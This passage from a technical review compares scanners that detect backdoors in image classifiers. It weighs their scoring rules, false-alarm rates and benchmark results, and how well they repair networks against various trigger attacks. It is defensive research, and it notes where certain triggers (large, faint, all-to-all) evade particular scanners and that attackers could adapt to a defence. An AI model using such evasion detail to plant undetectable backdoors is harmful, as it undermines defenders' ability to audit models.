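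Qiao and colleagues write that a class counts as attacked if MESA finds a trigger whose success rate exceeds the threshold. This rule depends on the best trigger, while the published numbers are averages. An ordinary class would score somewhat higher by its best trigger than by its average, but probably not enough to close such a large gap.

DeepInspect aims for a similar success rate in every class and compares the trigger sizes, while MESA fixes the trigger size and compares the success rates. MESA relies on the unstated assumption that a trigger of the chosen size can't fool a clean classifier. This is reasonable for a 3×3 patch, which covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image. It becomes doubtful for larger triggers, since a big enough patch can make even a clean classifier assign images to almost any class. The experiment doesn't test this assumption, because all 51 classifiers had a backdoor.

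A threshold that works for one trigger size may also miss backdoors at another. A threshold of 70% would have been perfect on CIFAR-10, but it would have missed all six of Sun and colleagues' ImageNet backdoors, because MESA's triggers succeeded at most 65.3% of the time there.

MESA judges each class separately, without using a median or median absolute deviation, so extra target classes don't make one another harder to detect. If three classes have triggers that work 95% of the time, MESA flags all three.

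### Transfer to held-out images

DISTIL also uses a score with a fixed scale, but it measures probabilities instead of counting flipped images. Let δ be the pattern it generated for a source class and a target class. The scanner adds δ to held-out images x′ of the source class and computes

Score(δ) = E[ f(target | x′ + δ) − f(source | x′ + δ) ].

If the classifier now gives these images an average probability of 90% for the target and 3% for the source, the score is 0.87. If the pattern has no effect, the score is close to −1. If the pattern makes the classifier assign the images to a third class, the score is about 0. The classifier's overall score is the maximum over all pairs of classes.

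The score assumes that planted shortcuts transfer better than natural ones. Because the score is a maximum, a single strong natural shortcut between two similar classes is enough to cause a false alarm.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of classes. Suppose each pair in a clean classifier has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. The chance of a false alarm is then 9% for 10 classes, which have 90 pairs, and 84% for 43 classes, which have 1,806. For 130 classes, a false alarm is practically certain. Keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5% for 130 classes would require each pair's chance of exceeding the threshold to be about 1 in 330,000.

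DISTIL's results don't clearly decline as the number of classes grows. Its result was only 2.7 points lower in round 11 of TrojAI, where the classifiers have up to 130 classes, than in round 0, where they have 5. The rounds also differ in their triggers and training methods, so this comparison can't rule out an effect from the number of classes. Within a round, a threshold that rises with the number of classes might still improve the results.

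The threshold used for the published verdicts is unclear. In their pseudocode, Mirzaei and colleagues compare the final score with λ₂, the same symbol they use for the confidence threshold of about 0.95 for accepting a pattern. If the final threshold were also 0.95, a trigger that gave held-out images a probability of 96% for the target class and 2% for the source class would score 0.94 and pass as clean. The program may use a separate value for the final threshold. If the TrojAI results are AUROC values rather than accuracies, they required no threshold, and a defender would still have to find one.

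DISTIL has better data on false alarms than the older methods. BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, originally had only one clean classifier for each network design, so Mirzaei and colleagues tested 100 clean classifiers alongside the collection. However, they report a single accuracy for each attack, which doesn't separate missed backdoors from false alarms.

### All-to-all backdoors

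An all-to-all backdoor makes every class a target, but only for images from one source class, such as 3s for class 4.

An attack that gives each class a different target defeats DeepInspect's score in two ways. For class 4, the generator looks for a trigger that sends all images to that class, but the planted trigger does this only for 3s, so the recovered trigger has to be large. Even if the generator found small triggers, it would find them for all ten classes, and none would be unusually small. Chen and colleagues claim to cover only attacks that send all source classes to one target or to several.

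Measuring the trigger size for each pair of source and target classes, as they suggest for clean-label attacks, would probably help here too. Ten classes have 90 pairs, and the backdoor makes the trigger unusually small for 10 of them, or 11%. This is well below the 25% at which the deviation factor breaks down. The share falls as the number of classes rises, so the test would work for most classifiers, but it would require generating many more triggers.

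GangSweep measures persistence separately for each source class, so the pairs the attacker planted could pass the 90% filter. The anomaly index would then fail, because it detects a class whose logits shift differently from the others, and here all the classes have the same kind of backdoor. Zhu and colleagues did not test this case.

For MESA, the planted trigger sends one source class out of nine to any given target. Its success rate is therefore about 11% for every class, which is closer to MESA's 5.8% for ordinary classes than to its 94.3% for targets. A threshold of 8% could in principle separate 11% from 5.8%, but would leave little protection against false alarms.

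DISTIL suits this attack much better because it searches and scores each pair separately and needs only one pair to work. Mirzaei and colleagues tested it on eleven all-to-all attacks, with results from 81.3% for TrojanNN to 90.8% for BadNets. These are 2.4 to 5.7 points lower than their CIFAR-10 results for the same attacks with a single target class, though they don't specify which dataset the all-to-all classifiers used. DISTIL also normally identifies the target class of the best pair as the attacker's target, which Mirzaei and colleagues note is meaningless in an all-to-all attack.

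### What happens to the variety

None of these scores uses the spread of the triggers that a generator can produce. DeepInspect reduces each class to one trigger size, and DISTIL keeps one pattern per pair of classes. MESA is designed to spread its triggers widely, but it then averages their success rates. GangSweep's V measures a spread, but it compares the effects of perturbations on different images, and its generator produces only one perturbation for each image.

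Variety among the generated triggers can even weaken a verdict. Suppose DeepInspect's generator produced triggers for the target class with sizes from 12 to 54, depending on the noise, and the scanner used their average of 33. In the example with ten classes, the deviation factor would fall from 4.3 to 1.9, just below the threshold. A generator that produced only the smallest trigger would give a clearer result. The scanner could use the smallest trigger from each class instead of the average, but this would also lower the sizes for ordinary classes.

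The spread of the generated triggers could still contain useful information. MESA's theory suggests a natural score, the volume of the set of triggers whose success rate exceeds a given threshold. For a 3×3 patch, this set is probably empty for ordinary classes, so its volume gives no information beyond the success rate. For larger patches, every class may have some working triggers, and the volume could then distinguish a broad region created by a backdoor from a few isolated adversarial patterns. MESA's entropy estimate is too unreliable to measure this volume directly. A simpler test would be to change a recovered trigger's pixels by random amounts and record how quickly its success rate falls, on both clean and backdoored classifiers.

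## How generators compare with single-trigger optimization

Most published comparisons appear in papers that introduce a new scanner, with Neural Cleanse as the baseline. The developers know their own method better than its rivals, and they choose which attacks to test. A few other groups have since run DeepInspect, GangSweep and MESA and obtained less favourable results for the generators.

### Large and faint triggers

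Neural Cleanse assumes that the attacker's trigger is small, so a generator should have its largest advantage on large triggers. Chen and colleagues backdoored traffic sign classifiers with squares of different sizes. DeepInspect detected all of them, while Neural Cleanse missed the 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 pixel squares.

Neural Cleanse's miss at 2×2 is odd, because it looks for small masks and a four-pixel trigger should suit it. The cause may be the images used for the search. DeepInspect is meant for defenders without clean data, so Chen and colleagues ran both methods on images from model inversion. This is a fair test for such defenders, but Neural Cleanse normally uses clean images, and synthetic ones can lead a search to adversarial perturbations. Chen and colleagues also tried both methods with clean data and report, without numbers, that DeepInspect's detection was "comparable" to Neural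 Cleanse's. DeepInspect's main advantage may therefore be that it works better with poor images.

Zhu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse with real images on their Firefox logo triggers for GTSRB. GangSweep had named the right class in all eight tests of these triggers. With the logo in the corner, Neural Cleanse's anomaly index was 2.56 at 4×4 pixels and 2.21 at 8×8, but it fell below the threshold of 2 at 12×12 (1.8) and 16×16 (1.6). Neural Cleanse missed triggers of these two larger sizes with both synthetic and real images, so it does seem to be weak on large patches. However, the two patches cover 14% and 25% of a 32×32 image, so a person might notice them.

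Zhu and colleagues also spread the logo over the whole image. At a transparency of 0.1, which leaves the logo almost opaque, Neural Cleanse had an index of 5.47, about twice its result for the 4×4 logo. Such a high index is surprising because a mask for the full overlay would have a very large L1 norm. Neural Cleanse probably found a small part of the logo that was enough to activate the backdoor. As the logo fades, each part has less effect, so the mask must cover a larger area. The index fell to 3.06 at a transparency of 0.2, where Neural Cleanse flagged both the target and one ordinary class, and to 1.8 and 1.6 at 0.4 and 0.6.

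GangSweep also did better on faint triggers in an outside test. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GangSweep, Neural Cleanse and MESA against faint stripes that cover the whole image. On GTSRB, GangSweep found 81% of the poisoned classes, MESA 19% and Neural Cleanse 10%. On MNIST, GangSweep found 78% and Neural Cleanse 11%, but GangSweep's accuracy over all classes was only 53%, so it must have flagged many ordinary classes too.

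The group was promoting its own scanner, so it had little reason to favour any of the three. But it may not have got the best possible results from Neural Cleanse, which apparently failed to find a working trigger for the GTSRB stripes. The trigger it recovered changed the classifier's prediction on only 8% of images, whereas the method normally adjusts its size penalty until the trigger works on more than 99%.

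### Several triggers or several targets

A single recovered patch may miss the attacker's other triggers for the same class. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a CIFAR-10 backdoor. With the trigger in its usual place, the attack still succeeded 7.80% of the time after repair with Neural Cleanse's patch and 0.44% after repair with GangSweep's perturbations. The gap widened sharply, to 74.9% against 0.60%, when the attacker flipped some images horizontally so that the trigger could also appear in the opposite corner. When the attacker instead shrank some images and padded the edges, which moves the trigger inwards, the rates were 18.8% and 1.60%.

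The result changes when each trigger has its own target class. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with one trigger for class 8 and another for class 1. Neural Cleanse found 89% of the poisoned classes, MESA 88% and GangSweep 78%. This makes sense because Neural Cleanse searches each class separately, with only one trigger to find in each search.

Chen and colleagues tested a third arrangement, in which one square trigger leads to a randomly chosen target. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor with three, five and seven possible targets, while DeepInspect missed it only with seven. Both methods again worked from synthetic images, so this test has the same weakness as the one with different trigger sizes.

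### Triggers that change with the image

The largest comparison on sample-specific triggers uses BackdoorBench. Mirzaei and colleagues tested twelve scanners, including DISTIL, against eleven attacks on three datasets. The networks include convolutional designs such as ResNet and VGG as well as a vision transformer. Several of the attacks change their trigger with the image. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on two of them, the input-aware attack and SSBA, for five of the scanners:

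| Attack and dataset | Neural Cleanse | SmoothInv | BTI-DBF | TRODO | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 58.1 | 69.7 | 79.2 | 71.7 | 93.2 |
| Input-aware, GTSRB | 51.9 | 69.8 | 79.1 | 64.5 | 91.3 |
| Input-aware, Tiny ImageNet | 58.2 | 66.4 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 90.2 |
| SSBA, CIFAR-10 | 66.1 | 79.6 | 72.6 | 81.2 | 90.3 |
| SSBA, GTSRB | 66.4 | 79.2 | 73.9 | 72.3 | 85.6 |
| SSBA, Tiny ImageNet | 52.2 | 77.6 | 70.8 | 72.1 | 83.9 |

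DISTIL leads the next best scanner by 12 to 14 points on the input-aware attack and by 6 to 9 on SSBA. These results don't show that a scanner needs a different trigger for each image, because DISTIL returns one fixed pattern per pair of classes. SmoothInv, Sun and Kolter's single-pattern search, beat BTI-DBF on SSBA in all three datasets, although BTI-DBF's generator can change its output with the image.

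Across all 33 combinations of attack and dataset, DISTIL scored highest in 25 and averaged 88.5%. BTI-DBF averaged 81.3%, TRODO 78.6%, SmoothInv 74.2% and Neural Cleanse 58.8%. BTI-DBF beat DISTIL on the clean-label attack LC in all three datasets, by 1.0 to 3.5 points, and on WaNet in CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, by just over 2 points. Its advantage on WaNet is plausible because its generator can reproduce a warp, which a fixed pattern can't. TRODO, which doesn't reconstruct triggers, scored highest in the remaining three combinations.

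Mirzaei and colleagues' scores for Neural Cleanse look too low. They report 76.4% for BadNets patches on CIFAR-10, whereas Dong and colleagues measured 95.0% on CIFAR-10 classifiers with small patches. Mirzaei and colleagues also report 38.7% for the TrojanNN attack on Tiny ImageNet, which would be worse than random guessing if half the classifiers were clean. They gave the competing methods 1% of the clean data, which may explain part of the difference. DISTIL's lead over Neural Cleanse is therefore probably exaggerated, and its lead over the other methods could be too.

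The gap is smaller when a scanner has to identify the target class. On GTSRB, DISTIL identified the right class for 73% of the backdoored classifiers, BTI-DBF for 65% and Neural Cleanse for 42%. The published rates for individual attacks are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 classifiers per attack. If so, DISTIL identified the right class for about 160 of 220 classifiers and BTI-DBF for about 143. For BadNets patches, DISTIL, BTI-DBF and SmoothInv all reached 80%.

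*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) may help explain why BTI-DBF does well on attacks such as WaNet. The study measured how much ten attacks change the image, the classifier's internal features and its weights. WaNet and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image, changed the image very little but often left clear traces inside the network. In those cases, a scanner that examines internal features has more evidence of an attack than one that measures trigger size.

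Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences, including Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF but not DeepInspect, GangSweep or DISTIL. They used the results to check their measurements and found that no defence uses every kind of trace.

### Plain patches on TrojAI

Of the single-trigger optimization methods compared with DISTIL, K-Arm performs best. It treats choosing which class to search as a multi-armed bandit problem, which means repeatedly choosing among options whose rewards are uncertain. K-Arm spends most of its computing time on the classes that look most promising, rather than finishing the search for one class before starting the next.

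Mirzaei and colleagues compared the methods on six rounds of TrojAI, where most triggers are patches. The last row shows DISTIL with fixed settings instead of settings tuned on TrojAI's training networks.

| Scanner | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 75.1 | 72.1 | 63.0 | 61.4 | 58.6 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| K-Arm | 91.3 | 90.0 | 76.4 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 61.7 | 80.1 |
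| DISTIL | 83.1 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 81.5 |
| DISTIL, untuned | 80.6 | 76.4 | 72.8 | 74.1 | 78.0 | 73.3 | 75.9 |

K-Arm leads in rounds 0, 1 and 3. DISTIL's slightly higher average depends on round 11, where it scored 80.4% and none of the eleven other methods scored above 61.7%. Without that round, K-Arm averages 83.8% and DISTIL 81.7%.

Untuned DISTIL does worse than K-Arm in every round except round 11. K-Arm may therefore be the better choice for patches if a defender has no similar networks with known backdoors. But K-Arm's settings may suit TrojAI unusually well. It scored only 75.7% on BackdoorBench's CIFAR-10 networks with BadNets patches, although there is no obvious reason why a plain square should be harder to find than TrojAI's polygons.

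K-Arm also had an advantage, because it used clean images and the default version of DISTIL did not. With clean images, DISTIL averages 83.7% over the five rounds before round 11, almost exactly the same as K-Arm, and its lead in round 11 grows to 22 points. Mirzaei and colleagues don't explain why the rivals fail in round 11. The large number of classes can't be the whole reason, since DISTIL must search even more combinations than a method that runs once per class.

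These results are enough to reject a general claim that generators beat single-trigger optimization. Neural Cleanse is far behind DISTIL on TrojAI, but K-Arm, which also searches for one trigger at a time, is not far behind. The TrojAI final report provides separate supporting evidence, as a Purdue team's trigger inversion reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on four of the programme's image datasets.

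Sun, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent winner on patches either. GangSweep and Neural Cleanse each found 99% of the poisoned classes on MNIST, while on GTSRB GangSweep found 80% and Neural Cleanse 70%. On a network that recognizes 83 celebrities, with a coloured square placed over the face as the trigger, Neural Cleanse found 95% and GangSweep 56%. When the trigger was a smile, Neural Cleanse found 72% and GangSweep 62%. MESA did worst in all four tests, even though the group had combined it with a later refinement.

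### Rebuilding DeepInspect

The most direct independent test of DeepInspect is unfavourable. It comes from *TROJANZOO*, in which Pang, Zhang and colleagues built a public platform that runs attacks and defences under the same conditions, and included their own implementation of DeepInspect. They trained ten backdoored networks for each of eight attacks and computed the anomaly index of the target class.

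On six of the eight attacks, Neural Cleanse's average index was between 2.12 and 3.08, above the usual threshold of 2. One of the two attacks it missed adds a separate module to the network, and the other optimizes the trigger and the network together. DeepInspect's highest average index was 0.76. Its index was 0.54 on BadNets, although Chen and colleagues reported deviation factors of 3.59 and 3.15 for the same type of attack.

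DeepInspect recovered a trigger of about the right size for the target class. Its mask norm was 9.65, compared with 9 for the attacker's BadNets patch and 4.98 for the trigger recovered by Neural Cleanse. DeepInspect's index was low because this size did not stand out from the sizes for ordinary classes. The recovered trigger was also mostly in the wrong place. Of the pixels covered by either the real trigger or the recovered one, only 25% were covered by both, compared with 55% for Neural Cleanse.

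One possible explanation is that the generator produced small, ineffective triggers for ordinary classes. This can happen when the size penalty is too strong, and too little training could have the same effect. Chen and colleagues' paper gives no values for the weights or the size limit, so anyone rebuilding the method has to choose their own. DeepInspect took about 410 seconds per network on the platform and Neural Cleanse about 1,800, although Chen and colleagues had found Neural Cleanse faster on small networks.

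The failure may therefore come from the settings rather than from the idea of a shared generator. But a defender would face the same difficulty and couldn't check the settings against a known backdoor. None of these outside tests has replicated Chen and colleagues' detection results.

Pang and colleagues conclude that attackers could evade most existing defences by adapting to the particular defence in use. There is no clear reason to expect generators to be an exception.

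### Object detectors

DISTIL's version for object detection scored 63.7% on round 10 of TrojAI, which contains clean and backdoored object detectors of two designs. The next best method, a single-trigger search that favours connected shapes, scored 54.3%. Neural Cleanse scored 51.1% and K-Arm 46.3%.

If half the object detectors are clean, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so DISTIL is the only method in the comparison that does much better than chance. But it would still misclassify more than a third of the detectors, which is too many for a defender to rely on it alone. The other methods were also weak baselines for this task because they were originally designed for image classifiers. Mirzaei and colleagues cite *Django*, a scanner designed for object detectors, but leave it out of the comparison.

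### Speed

Chen and colleagues timed DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse on the same graphics card. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster on MNIST, which has 10 classes, and 1.2 times faster on GTSRB, which has 43. DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster on a ResNet-18 with 1,000 classes and up to 9.7 times faster on face recognition networks with 2,622 classes.

A better single-trigger search could reduce DeepInspect's speed advantage. Wang and colleagues made Neural Cleanse four times faster on a network with 1,283 classes by stopping unpromising searches early. Chen and colleagues don't mention this shortcut. If they ran Neural Cleanse without it, and it would have saved as much time on their networks, DeepInspect's advantage would fall to about 1.3 times with 1,000 classes and 2.4 times with 2,622. K-Arm also concentrates on promising classes, so it would be a better comparison for large networks.

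GangSweep's timings are harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues report that it was slower than Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 network, taking 913 seconds rather than 653, but 8.3 times faster on a face recognition network with 2,622 classes. Unlike DeepInspect, GangSweep trains a new generator for every class, so it has to train 2,622 generators to scan the face recognition network.

If each generator took about 91 seconds, as on CIFAR-10, a full scan of the face network would take 2.8 days. Neural Cleanse, which takes 8.3 times as long, would need 23 days. Zhu and colleagues say they ran each detection experiment ten times, so it seems unlikely that they ran them all on a laptop graphics card.

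If Neural Cleanse instead took 14.6 seconds per class, as it did on Wang and colleagues' face network, GangSweep would have 1.8 seconds to train each generator. A single pass through the 2,622 validation images would require processing about 1,500 images per second, and Zhu and colleagues mention training for up to about 15 passes. Training that fast is also implausible for images of 224×224 pixels.

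They may have timed only some of the classes and compared the averages. Their chart of anomaly indices fits this explanation, since it covers the other four datasets but not the face network. The speedup would then come from faster training within each class. A generator needs only a few passes through the images, while Neural Cleanse has to keep adjusting the weight of its size penalty as it searches.

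Timings by Sun, Zhang and colleagues make a per-class advantage more believable. They report seconds per sample:

| Dataset | Classes | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse | MESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.36 | 2.32 | 15.91 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 12.04 | 74.84 | 430.24 |
| Celebrity faces | 83 | 57.33 | 249.69 | 3,320.87 |

GangSweep was 1.7 to 6.2 times faster than Neural Cleanse here, even on MNIST, while MESA was 6 to 13 times slower. Using a generator doesn't by itself make a scanner fast. MESA is slow because it trains a statistics network alongside each generator, and DISTIL is slow because it runs diffusion separately for every pair of classes.

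### Repair

DeepInspect and GangSweep both reduce the attack's success rate to below 10% on every network their developers tested:

| Network and trigger | DeepInspect, before and after | GangSweep, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 100.0% → 7.4% | 99.8% → 0.24% |
| GTSRB, square | 98.9% → 8.8% | 98.9% → 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10, square | Not tested | 99.0% → 0.44% |
| Face recognition, square | 99.9% → 9.7% | 97.1% → 5.60% |
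| Face recognition, watermark | 97.4% → 8.9% | Not tested |
| ResNet-18, 1,000 classes | 98.3% → 9.4% | Not tested |
| Ten ImageNet classes, hidden trigger | Not tested | 76.8% → 9.60% |

GangSweep's lower rates may reflect its fine-tuning data rather than a better generator, because it fine-tunes on real images and DeepInspect on synthetic ones. With clean data, DeepInspect's rate falls to about 3%. Wang and colleagues reached 0.57% on MNIST with one recovered trigger and real images, so when the trigger is a plain square, image quality may matter more than the choice between a generator and a single-trigger search.

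GangSweep's repair of the face recognition network may also look better than it is. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the network on their entire validation set of 2,622 images, and they list the same number of images for testing. If these are the same images, the network was tested on images it had already been trained on with the correct labels. Clean accuracy rose from 70.8% to 80.6%, but it rose almost as much on CIFAR-10, where the repair used only a tenth of the validation data, so the overlap can't explain every such gain.

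Mirzaei and colleagues provide the widest comparison of repairs. They fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks with each method's recovered triggers and 1% of the clean training data. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, in percent:

| Attack | Before | Neural Cleanse | SmoothInv | BTI-DBF | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.4 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Blended | 99.7 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
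| BppAttack | 99.8 | 97.6 | 90.8 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| Input-aware | 94.6 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| LC | 99.9 | 18.7 | 18.5 | 12.3 | 10.7 |
| LF | 30.2 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| SIG | 97.1 | 32.8 | 20.6 | 14.8 | 12.8 |
| SSBA | 97.1 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| TrojanNN | 100.0 | 11.6 | 12.1 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| WaNet | 85.7 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| Average | 89.9 | 25.5 | 22.0 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

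For a plain patch, all four methods did about equally well, and SmoothInv had the lowest attack success rate. The generators had their clearest advantage on BppAttack, where the pixel changes depend on the colours of each image. Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv had almost no effect on it, while BTI-DBF and DISTIL reduced its success rate to about 10%. Without BppAttack, Neural Cleanse would average 17.5%, still twice DISTIL's 8.6%.

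BTI-DBF could probably do better than it does in the table. Mirzaei and colleagues used only the triggers that each rival recovered. They left out the repeated rounds of training and repair that brought BTI-DBF's rate for BadNets down to 1.36% in its developers' tests.

The LF result is weak evidence for or against any of the methods, because the attack succeeded only 30.2% of the time to begin with. Tajalli and colleagues warn that a backdoor that never worked well may appear easy to remove.

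Repairing models with DISTIL lowered average clean accuracy from 90.1% to 88.0%, while repairing them with Neural Cleanse lowered it to 85.7%. The drop varied between attacks, and on SSBA it was larger with DISTIL (6.7 points) than with Neural Cleanse (3.7 points).

Repair is also a lenient test of a recovered trigger's quality. According to Sun, Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuning with random images in place of triggers can bring the attack success rate below 30% if the defender knows the target class. A recovered trigger that lowers the rate from nearly 100% to 10% does better, but much of that drop may not depend on the trigger's quality. None of the repair experiments on DeepInspect, GangSweep or DISTIL includes random images as a control.

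Pang and colleagues found a more serious problem when they repaired a backdoored ten-class network with the trigger from Neural Cleanse and then inspected it with ABS, another scanner. Before the repair, only the target class had a small, reliable trigger. Afterwards, ABS found one for every class, each with a mask norm of about 16 and a success rate of about 94%. The same thing happened when they repaired the network with the attacker's original trigger, so recovering the trigger more accurately would not have prevented it.

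Neural Cleanse classified the repaired network as clean. We would expect this from an outlier test, since no class stands out when all are equally vulnerable. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of test when they reported that their repaired networks passed DeepInspect's own inspection. A better check would find the smallest working trigger for each class and compare its size with that for a clean network of the same design.

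These comparisons also don't settle whether having many triggers improves repair. The closest test remains MESA's experiment on 3×3 patches, in which a varied set worked more reliably than one recovered patch. GangSweep succeeded against flipped triggers, which shows the value of covering both corners, but a defender might achieve the same by flipping the patch from Neural Cleanse during fine-tuning.
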